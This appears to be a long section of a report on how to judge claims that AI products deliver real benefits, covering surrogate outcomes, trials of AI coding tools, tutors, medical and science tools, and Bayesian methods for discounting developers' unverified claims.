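When developers launch a model, they usually publish its benchmark scores, which are surrogate outcomes. Guyatt and colleagues consider evidence most likely to be rated down when it relies on surrogates, because improvements in them have so often failed to help patients. Better heart function on a scan, for instance, does not guarantee that people with heart failure will live longer.

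The size of the penalty depends on how reliably the surrogate predicts the final outcome. In people with kidney failure, blood levels of calcium and phosphate are a very indirect guide to whether they will break a bone, so Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating of the evidence by two levels. Bone density is a better guide, so they may lower it by only one.

To validate a surrogate, researchers must show that a change in it predicts a change in the final outcome, not just that the two are correlated. Patients with a narrowing of the heart's mitral valve tend to have fewer symptoms if the opening is larger, so six trials comparing two procedures measured the opening, but none followed symptoms over the long term. The correlation makes it plausible that the procedure that leaves a larger opening also leaves patients better off, but does not establish it. Partly for this reason, the reviewers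 rated the evidence on symptoms as very low.

The most convincing validation comes from a set of trials that measured both. An analyst takes the treatment's effect on each measure in every trial and fits a line through the points:

effect on final outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate

If the points lie close to the line and b is clearly above zero, the surrogate is useful, and the analyst can use the line to estimate how much the surrogate has to improve before patients are likely to benefit. If the points are scattered, the surrogate predicts very little, even if it seems sensible.

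Each data point linking an AI benchmark score to real outcomes would have to come from a trial that compared people using a model with a known score to people using a weaker model or none, and measured what happened to the patients or customers. Evaluations of AI scribes rarely do all of this. Even for the simpler link between minutes saved and visits gained, Rotenstein and colleagues supply only one data point, which is not enough to show how one varies with the other.

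Some problems would remain even with more trials. A developer can train a model for a particular benchmark, which may raise the score without improving much else. Once the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark can no longer distinguish them, though they may still differ in ordinary use. A line fitted for one use may also not hold for another, so a score that predicts good discharge letters may not predict safe triage. A high score is still decent evidence of capability, and a model that fails a fair test of a task is unlikely to deliver benefits that depend on that task.

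### When the product keeps changing

NICE commissioned its Decision Support Unit, based at the University of Sheffield, to find out whether its methods would work for newer kinds of AI. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 documents, about half of them guidance or policy papers. It uses "frontier AI" unusually, to mean systems whose effects depend on how an organisation sets them up and which keep changing after they go into use. This would include an assistant inside the patient record that drafts notes and prepares follow-up, but not a fixed program that flags a collapsed lung on an X-ray. Because the definition is based on stability, a fairly modest scribe might qualify.

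Hill and colleagues describe an accuracy-to-impact gap, in which a system performs well on technical measures but care does not improve. A tool that gets patients through a clinic faster may also lead to more follow-up tests, new kinds of error and extra checking. They note that such trade-offs have appeared where AI replaced human readers in breast screening. A system can also have high average accuracy and still make rare, dangerous errors. One of the systems they discuss handles much of an online urgent-care visit by itself, and its developers compared it with clinicians over 500 real encounters. Even if a system made no dangerous errors in 500 encounters, its true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as one in 170.

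This is one reason Hill and colleagues want assessors to evaluate the human and the AI together. Suppose two hospitals buy the same tool. At one, a clinician checks every output, while at the other someone checks a sample once a week. The second hospital will probably save more time and miss more mistakes, and testing the software alone would not predict either hospital's result. Staff may also come to trust the tool too much, or lose skills they no longer practise. HTA already assesses cancer screening similarly, as a service that includes the people who read the scans and follow up the results.

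A health service needs to know how an AI system compares with current care, but many studies compare one algorithm with another or run an algorithm on old records. Current care is also hard to define because it may already include AI, as some clinicians use general chatbots without their employer's approval. For a hospital where this happens, the alternative to buying an official tool is unsupervised use of an unofficial one. The official tool would then save less time than a comparison with no AI suggests, but its safety benefit might be larger.

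Results from one site may not transfer to another. For most drugs, Guyatt and colleagues see little reason to worry if the patients in a trial differ somewhat from those in the clinic, because relative effects are usually similar. The concern is greater for AI because hospitals differ in data, software, staffing and training, all of which affect how well the system works.

Hill and colleagues consider all of these problems familiar from other technologies, although AI makes them worse. They think AI differs because the product itself is unstable. A supplier can replace the underlying model, alter its instructions, change the documents it draws on, adjust its safety filters or connect it to other software. Any of these could change the product's effects while the name on the contract stays the same, so a sound study gradually stops describing what people are using. It is also unclear which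 changes should trigger a new assessment. Strict rules may tempt suppliers to make updates quietly, while loose rules may let important changes through.

Evidence decay predates AI. Glucose monitors for people with diabetes have changed so much since the late 1990s that guideline writers must either exclude older studies or lower their rating for indirectness. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from COVID-19, but the Omicron variant then made those results a poor guide to treatment. In GRADE's terms, decay is indirectness that grows over time. However, an AI system can change overnight without its users noticing, whereas a new glucose monitor is visibly a new device. Hill and colleagues also make this point, and it is probably the strongest part of their case that the problem is new. Their remedies include tying each recommendation to a specified version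 and set-up, and making some recommendations conditional on further evidence.

Frequent updates also make validated surrogates more valuable for AI than for drugs. A trial that follows patients for two years may report on a version that is no longer sold. If researchers had already shown that a quick test predicts patient outcomes for that use, the supplier could run it after each update and apply the older trial's result to the new version with reasonable confidence. Without that validation, a good score shows only that the new version still does well on the test.

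### The least evidence for each kind of claim

The minimums below are for decisions that would be costly to reverse.

| Type of claim | Example | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The scribe writes accurate notes | Blinded checks of the current version's output on typical cases it has not seen before |
| Use | Doctors rely on it | Usage logs covering everyone with access, including those who gave up |
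| Time saved | Notes take two minutes less | A randomised or closely matched comparison using measured time, including time spent on corrections |
| More work done | The hospital treats more patients | A count of patients treated, compared with similar clinics without the tool over the same months |
| Better outcomes | Patients recover sooner | A randomised trial that measures recovery, or a surrogate validated for the same use |
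| Benefit after an update | The new version works as well as the old one | A repeat of a validated surrogate test, with monitoring of outcomes in ordinary use |
| Influence on other developers | A company's safety practice spreads | Records showing that rivals adopted the practice because of the company, and evidence that it reduced risk |

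## How have AI benefit claims fared when tested?

Few AI products have evidence that would meet these minimums. But researchers have tested claims about AI in programming, education, medicine and science. In several cases they measured both an early gain, such as the amount of code written, and something closer to the outcome people wanted.

### Programming

The best-known test is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI tools it studied are long out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer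 with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). The trial was small and covered only experts working on mature projects, but it showed that people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include no effect.

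METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

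It is hard to know how much larger the true speed-up is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) fills in the missing tasks and developers with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. The first trial had a milder version of the same problem. One participant recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

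Company records avoid this difficulty because nobody has to give up the tool, but they have other problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. By the tenth month, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as before the order.

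The increase in output supports a bold claim about AI, though AI may not have caused all of it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted changes among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. That left an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and could reflect better models, automated code review or something unrelated to AI. The size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

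The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but code can be hard to maintain without being reversed. Spending on the main AI tool per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use.

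More pull requests are useful only if they lead to better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this question in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install).

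The explanation in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* is that people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. At each stage, output depends on the material coming in and on human effort, and neither easily replaces the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. If both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, an assumption made here only for illustration, that estimate gives:

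output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Over several such stages, a large increase in lines of code can produce only a modest increase in releases.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of four large app marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. People may need time to discover the new apps, or the extra apps may not be very good. The study behind these figures was not randomised, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

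AI developers may be an example of this. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with his modelling. If he is right, the gain in research output is much smaller than the gain in code, but still very large.

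### Education

Trials of AI tutors have produced both gains and losses. The effects are measured in standard deviations (SD), which describe how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested Google's Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone and found a learning gain, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations (SD). The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms, half of which used the tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs, and an outside organisation set the tests. Google and Fab AI equate the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra learning. That figure is large because the conversion implies that a typical year of school in poorer countries adds only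 about 0.15 to 0.2 SD.

The developer ran this trial, which lasted less than a term. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics experiments, the balanced panel contained 1,423 students, about a fifth fewer than had enrolled. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The estimates imply that a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 SD. This matters because the tool's appeal is that it could help students without good teachers.

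In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned grades within each school to use Khan Academy with the tutor in remedial mathematics sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy's exercises without AI. The trial had no group that used the exercises alone, so it can't rule out a small contribution from the tutor. But students rarely asked the tutor for help. Almost all tried it, yet the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

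In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who runs Khan Academy, focuses instead on the 0.14 SD that Oreopoulos and Low estimate for a full year of active participation. As with colonoscopy, the buyer, here a school district, needs the smaller figure from the same trial, which allows for students who leave or skip sessions. Neither figure isolates the AI tutor's effect.

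The third trial found harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American university. When they compared sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Final grades are also a less uniform measure than a common test. Still, the fall in participation makes it plausible that students learned less because they used the tutor instead of exercises and discussions.

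*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. In the trial of 7,200 students, instructors designed their own AI tools, including practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. Scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD, with a range from 0.06 to 0.59. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their classes. That may be right, but the trial included no centrally designed tools for comparison. The instructors had also volunteered. Late in the study, the researchers decided to exclude courses whose exams allowed AI, a sensible choice they had not registered in advance.

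Students' opinions were a poor guide to these results. Among those who answered a survey, 16 times as many said the AI had improved their experience as said it had made it worse. Their answers suggested that both learning and satisfaction would improve, but only learning did, and the courses' official ratings did not rise.

AI can also affect students who don't use it themselves. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a randomised trial that gave teachers an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated, and those with weaker teachers scored lower in final exams. The lead researcher, Alp Sungu, suspects that some teachers relied too heavily on the assistant.

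### Medicine

Breast screening is one of the clearest successes. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0) and did 44% fewer readings.

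Finding more cancers is only an intermediate result, since some of them might never have caused harm. A better test is how many women develop "interval" cancers, which appear after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, though chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed only to show that AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did, with far less work for radiologists. It tested one AI system in one country and has not shown whether fewer women die.

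A tool can improve clinicians' decisions without a detectable effect on patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. The assistant was built on a model from OpenAI, which also helped run the study. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant, though it may have improved the records as well as the care. When the clinics later contacted patients, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so detecting a benefit this way would take a very large study.

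There is less evidence on value for money. *Systematic Review of Health Economic Evaluations Focused on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Voets et al., 2022) found that the evaluations often focused on costs and included little about health. Such evaluations also tend to cover immature products, be done by people with a stake in the result, and omit details needed to check them. The net health effect of most medical AI is therefore still unknown, even where a trial has found that the software works.

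### Science

In science, the main evidence is scientists' reports about their own work. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. AI seems to help scientists produce ideas faster than they can test them, a bottleneck similar to the one in code review.

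A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. If AI helps a scientist choose the best ten ideas from a hundred instead of from twenty, the experiments may be more valuable even though there are no more of them. The survey did not measure discoveries, so it can't show whether this happens. The seven-hour figure is also uncertain, since the developers in METR's study badly misjudged their own speed. In a survey about how much AI raises the speed and value of people's work, METR (2026) warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. Google also had a financial interest in the seven-hour figure because it sells AI to scientists.

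### How much of the gain gets through?

When a study measures both an early and a later effect, the later one is usually smaller. The last column of the table shows the later percentage divided by the earlier one.

| Tool | Earlier effect | Later effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete for programmers (Demirer and colleagues) | 36% more commits | 10% more releases | 28% |
| Autocomplete and coding agents together (Demirer and colleagues) | 180% more commits | 30% more releases | 17% |
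| AI scribes (Rotenstein and colleagues) | 10% less time on documentation | 1.7% more visits | 17% |
| Clinical assistant in Nairobi (Korom and colleagues) | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | 12% fewer patients not feeling better | Unclear, as chance could explain the later effect |
| AI in breast screening (Gommers and colleagues) | 29% more cancers found | 12% fewer interval cancers | Unclear, for the same reason |

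The share of a gain that survives depends heavily on the units, so the figure of about a sixth does not apply to every gain. The scribes saved 16 minutes in an eight-hour clinic day, or 3.3% of the day, and visits rose by 1.7%, so about half of the saved time went to patients. A software release may contain more improvements than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain. But if the outcome is total use of new apps, none of the gain is visible yet.

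A buyer should care about the increase in releases, which can grow even when a smaller share of the gain in commits carries through to releases. That share was smaller with the full set of coding tools than with autocomplete alone, but the increase in releases was three times as large.

### Setting and model generation

Whether AI helps or harms can depend on the setting, as the two university trials show. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated analysis of studies on generative AI and mathematics, estimates an average gain of 0.68 SD when AI supplements ordinary teaching and 0.09 SD when it replaces the teacher. These averages include studies that weren't randomised, so the difference may have other causes. But the way AI was used also mattered in one experiment covered by *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Students who received guidance on using AI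 gained 0.86 SD on a test taken without AI, while those who used it without guidance gained 0.09 SD.

At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. METR's first trial, which used mature projects, was therefore a hard test, and a company with newer code might have benefited from the same tools. In He and colleagues' study, the heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive developers may have found more uses for AI.

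Better models matter too, but how much is unclear. METR's returning developers were slower with AI at first and apparently faster within a year, but their choice of tasks had also changed. When He and colleagues looked for an additional gain among AI users after each of three major model releases, they found none. Their estimates are imprecise because hardly any developers worked without AI by then.

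Newer AI models are not always better tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) had people prepare for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools, with different AI models or human tutors. AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains overall, a notable success for AI given that a human tutor costs $75 an hour. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model, produced the highest average gain, even though the study included the newer 3.6 and 3.7 versions.

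Future models could also remove some bottlenecks. If AI can reliably review code or run experiments as well as propose them, more of the early gain should reach the final outcome. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests with automated reviews has already risen from about 19% to 84%. Older studies may therefore underestimate what current systems can do.

### Which claims get tested?

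These studies are not a random sample of AI benefit claims, so the proportion that succeeded is weak evidence of how often such claims are true. Researchers study what they can count, so they are more likely to test AI's effects on code, exam scores and scans than whether it improves judgement or makes a job more interesting. They also need a product that enough people use and an organisation that will give them access. The company in He and colleagues' study was unusually keen on AI, and the instructors in Li and colleagues' study had ideas for using it, so both studies probably show larger benefits than an average organisation would get.

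Other kinds of selection make AI look worse. METR lost the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. Trials take time, so newer models have often replaced the ones tested by the time results appear. Surprising failures also attract attention, and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down became famous partly because it contradicted what most programmers believed.

People who drop out of a trial can distort its result in either direction. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of the science tutor Medly with pupils preparing for England's GCSE exams. Pupils with the tutor outperformed those without it by 0.33 SD. But 31% of the pupils who took the first test never took the last one, and more of them were in the group without the tutor. The comparison overstates Medly's benefit if the pupils who left that group were mostly strong, and understates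 it if they were mostly weak.

Publication bias may also make products that developers test themselves look better than they are, although Google registered its Sierra Leone trial in advance and describes it as the first of a series, so a missing trial would be easier to notice. Nobody has yet run a study that could disprove the largest claims for frontier AI, such as faster cures for disease or a safer industry, so this record does not include them.

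## How much should an unverified claim be discounted?

A public buyer with little evidence besides the developer's claim can still look at how much good comparable technologies have done. A standard way to combine the two, from Bayesian statistics, is to use that record as a starting estimate, called the prior, and adjust it in light of the claim.

### Averaging the claim with the record

Suppose a developer's own study finds that its software is worth £30 million a year to a health service. The study's standard error, the typical size of its error due to chance, is £10 million. Comparable technologies have produced £5 million a year on average, and their true benefits vary around that figure with a standard deviation of £10 million. The best estimate is an average in which each number counts in proportion to its precision, meaning one divided by the square of its uncertainty:

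estimate = (claim ÷ s² + record ÷ t²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ t²)

Here s is the uncertainty in the claim and t is the spread of the record. Both are £10 million, so the claim and the record get equal weight and the estimate is £17.5 million.

This assumes that only chance could have made the study wrong. But the developer may have chosen enthusiastic hospitals or an easy comparison, and the buyer can't tell how much that matters. Suppose the buyer allows for unknown bias with a further standard deviation of £10 million. The variances of independent errors add, so s² rises from 100 to 200 and the claim now counts half as much as the record. The estimate falls to £13.3 million, with a standard deviation of £8.2 million, so the buyer has discounted the claim by a little over half.

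The extra allowance covers bias that could raise or lower the estimate. A buyer who expects the study to overstate the product's benefit by, say, £5 million should subtract that first, which brings the estimate down to £11.7 million.

A more uncertain claim doesn't always deserve a larger discount. The blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you* that the discount depends on the ratio between the errors in the estimates and the spread of the true benefits. If studies of one kind of product are twice as uncertain as studies of another, but the true benefits of the first kind also vary twice as much, claims about both deserve the same discount.

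The record of past technologies also makes their benefits look more varied than they are, because it contains estimates, each with its own error. If past results have a standard deviation of £14 million and a typical study has a standard error of £10 million, the true benefits have a standard deviation of only about £10 million (14² − 10² ≈ 10²). For AI, trials of scribes, tutors and coding tools could start such a record, although an analyst would have to convert their results from minutes, test scores and software releases into pounds.

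### Why the best-looking claim is usually too high

Even honest claims tend to be too high when they were chosen for being high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose a health service compares three AI tools, each truly worth £5 million a year, using unbiased studies with a standard error of £10 million. It buys the tool with the highest estimate, which is probably one whose study overestimated its value. On average, the chosen tool will appear to be worth £13.5 million a year, or £20.4 million if there are ten such tools.

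The effect is smaller when the options differ in value. If the three tools are worth £5 million, £15 million and £25 million, the service picks the best one 73% of the time, but it would still overestimate the value of the tool it picks by £5.4 million on average. This estimate comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error. The figure in their original paper implied only £2.2 million.

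Choosing the highest estimate also favours the options with the worst evidence. titotal simulated 30 charities that were equally good on average, half of which had evaluations with four times as much error as the others. One of the poorly evaluated charities had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the poorly evaluated charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives. A public buyer could make the same mistake when comparing a well-tested scribe with an AI "doctor" tested only in a pilot.

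The Bayesian average corrects for this. In titotal's simulation, it multiplied the well-evaluated charities' estimates by 0.8 and the others' by 0.2, and the choice was then right about three-quarters of the time. Smith and Winkler showed that a decision-maker who ranks options by their adjusted estimates should not expect to be disappointed on average, provided the prior and the error estimates are right. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, points out that in practice it is hard to know where to get those probabilities.

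The correction also fails if the developer reports only its best result and hides the rest. Suppose the £30 million came from the best of ten pilots of the same tool, and the developer never mentioned the other nine. The best of ten such pilots overstates the benefit by £15.4 million on average, so the buyer should treat the claim as about £15 million before averaging it with the record. A significance test offers little protection. As *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) explains, the usual thresholds assume that nobody picks the best of several results. If a developer tests a worthless tool ten times at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of at least one significant success.

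Who pays for a study also matters. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on efficacy (plausible range 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions (19% to 51%). Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

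*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), the journal version of the review, found that the sponsored studies did about as well as others on most items of a standard checklist and were better at blinding, which means concealing who got which treatment. The bias may come from choices that such a checklist doesn't cover, such as a weak comparator, so an assessor who relies on the checklist alone could miss it. Part of the gap in results may not be bias, if companies mostly pay to test products that they have good reason to think will work.

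The 27% describes how often studies were favourable, not how far they exaggerated, so it would be a mistake to use it as a discount. Nineteen papers did compare effect sizes, but the reviewers could not combine them, as Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes. The review is a good reason to allow for bias in a developer's study, but the buyer still has to judge how much.

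### Other ways to set the discount

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses a simpler method. It tells officials to raise their estimates of costs and timescales and lower their estimates of benefits at the start of an appraisal, because such estimates have tended to be too optimistic. Officials should base the adjustments on past errors. If a department's similar projects delivered £60 million of benefits for every £100 million forecast, the department would cut a new benefit forecast by 40%.

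A department without such records can use generic figures from HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which draws on a study of large past projects. For equipment and development projects, these add as much as 200% to the capital cost. But the figures cover only costs and delays, and officials buying AI would most need one for benefits.

Reference-class forecasting applies the same idea to the whole range of past outcomes. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, compares each one's outcome with its forecast, and assumes the new project will fall somewhere in that range. A cautious buyer who wanted an 80% chance of receiving at least the planned benefit would plan on the share of the forecast that 80% of past projects met or exceeded.

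Structured expert elicitation uses experts' judgement to estimate a benefit when records are missing. Each expert privately gives a range for the benefit, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. A facilitator then helps them agree on a distribution or combines their answers with a formula. Some versions give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

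Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues used judgement more narrowly in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009). Their assessors first describe the ideal study for the decision, then list the biases and indirectness that make each real study fall short of it. For each shortcoming, they estimate how far it has probably shifted the result and how unsure they are. The analyst subtracts the total expected shift from the result and adds the uncertainty to the standard error. The extra £10 million in the worked example is a crude version of this.

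| Method | What it needs | Where it breaks without close precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism-bias adjustment | Forecasts and measured outcomes from similar projects | Few AI projects have run their course, and fewer have measured benefits |
| Reference-class forecasting | A class that is large enough for statistics and similar enough to be relevant | Several classes are defensible and give very different answers |
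| Expert elicitation | Experts with relevant experience who do not all rely on the same evidence | Test questions differ from the real one, and those who know the product best often work for its developer |
| Bias-adjusted synthesis | At least one real study, and assessors who can judge its flaws | There is nothing to adjust if nobody has measured the claimed outcome |

The choice of class can matter more than the choice of method. An AI scribe could be grouped with dictation software, electronic patient records or other generative AI. If the class in the worked example averaged £20 million instead of £5 million, the estimate would be £23.3 million instead of £13.3 million.

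A developer may say that its product is too new for any record to apply. If a buyer accepts this and widens the spread of the record, t, from £10 million to £30 million, the estimate rises to £25.5 million. It seems perverse to trust a claim more because the product is unfamiliar, and a buyer who knows so little about the product probably also knows little about how its studies go wrong. If the allowance for bias rises to £30 million as well, the estimate is £16.8 million, with a standard deviation of £21.8 million. The lack of precedents then has only a modest effect on the estimate but makes the buyer far less certain.

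The formula also assumes that extreme values are rare. titotal notes that a few enormous true benefits would call for smaller discounts, while a few enormous errors would call for larger ones. This is close to the real disagreement about frontier AI. Enthusiasts think a system might end a major disease, sceptics think such forecasts tend to go wildly wrong, and a record of scribes and tutors can't settle which side is right.

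Some people would rather not put numbers on such questions. In a discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, its author asks people to be more reluctant to "brute-force" their way through uncertainty with made-up probabilities. Another participant worries more about people who use no numbers. Both worries are reasonable, and working backwards from the decision is one way to address them. Suppose the software costs £12 million a year. With the allowance for bias at £10 million, the estimate falls below the cost only if comparable technologies are worth less than £3 million a year on average. HM Treasury calls this threshold a switching value and requires officials to calculate such values for their preferred option. A buyer may be able to judge whether the average is above £3 million without knowing what it is.

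### Expected benefit or statistical significance?

An estimated benefit of £13.3 million a year, minus a cost of £12 million, leaves an expected gain of £1.3 million. There is a 44% chance that the true benefit is less than the cost, so the gain is far from statistically significant.

The health economist Karl Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that the buyer should go ahead anyway. The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance* sets out the reasoning. The buyer has to choose either the new product or current practice, and can't avoid the choice by declaring the evidence inconclusive. Wrongly keeping the old product loses as much as wrongly adopting the new one if the difference in value is the same. Current practice therefore should get no special protection just because it came first, and refusing the software would lose £1.3 million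 a year on average. This argument applies when the buyer must choose now, and the calculation would change if the buyer could wait or couldn't reverse the decision.

The two rules can set very different thresholds. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, imagines a company considering an innovation that costs $10,000. Before any study, its benefit is as likely to be negative as positive, with a standard deviation of $100,000. If a study's standard error is also $100,000, the company should adopt the innovation when the estimated benefit is above $20,000. If the company required an estimate two standard errors above zero, the threshold would be $200,000.

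A significance test can also be too lenient. The original claim of £30 million is three standard errors above zero, a result that chance would produce about once in 700 studies of a worthless product. But if the software cost £15 million a year, the buyer should refuse it, because the discounted benefit is only £13.3 million.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens objected that any yes-or-no rule has a cut-off, which a statistician can convert into a significance level. Gelman answered that this level would change with the cost, the prior and the size of the study, so it would no longer be a fixed standard. A fixed standard can also imply a weighting of losses that few buyers would say they accept. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, calculated that a 5% test makes sense under one common approach only if losses from wrongly adopting something count 102 times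 as much as equal losses from wrongly rejecting it.

Tetenov gives a better defence of significance tests, which is that they discourage bad applications. A developer that knows its product is worthless will pay for a trial only if the chance of a lucky result, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the cost of the trial. The regulator can therefore deter such developers by setting the significance level at the cost of the trial divided by the profit. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts that level at about 15% for an average drug in its final trials. Tetenov's 2017 lecture, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, gives 2.7% for a drug with sales in the top tenth, because a larger profit makes a trial worth paying for even when the chance of success is smaller.

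Deterrence also has a drawback. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) found that the usual 5% threshold fits the median revenue in three drug markets reasonably well. But a strict threshold can discourage companies from testing good products that would earn little, such as drugs for rare diseases. Nobody notices these losses, because the products never reach the regulator.

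The argument applies only partly to AI. It assumes that the developer needs someone's approval, that studies are expensive and that a worthless product seldom does well in them. When a frontier developer decides whether to release its own model, there is no applicant to deter. A public buyer does have applicants, but their evidence may be cheap. Suppose a contract is worth £50 million to the developer. If a proper trial costs £5 million, a 10% significance level is enough to deter a developer with a worthless tool. If the buyer accepts a £50,000 survey of users, the level has to be below 0.1%. Even that won't help if users would praise the tool regardless, so the buyer would do better to insist on a proper trial.

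Developers can also search the same usage logs for dozens of possible benefits at almost no extra cost. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that a regulator should require stronger evidence for each result in this situation. If every additional claim needed its own costly study, the expense would be enough of a deterrent without a stricter standard.

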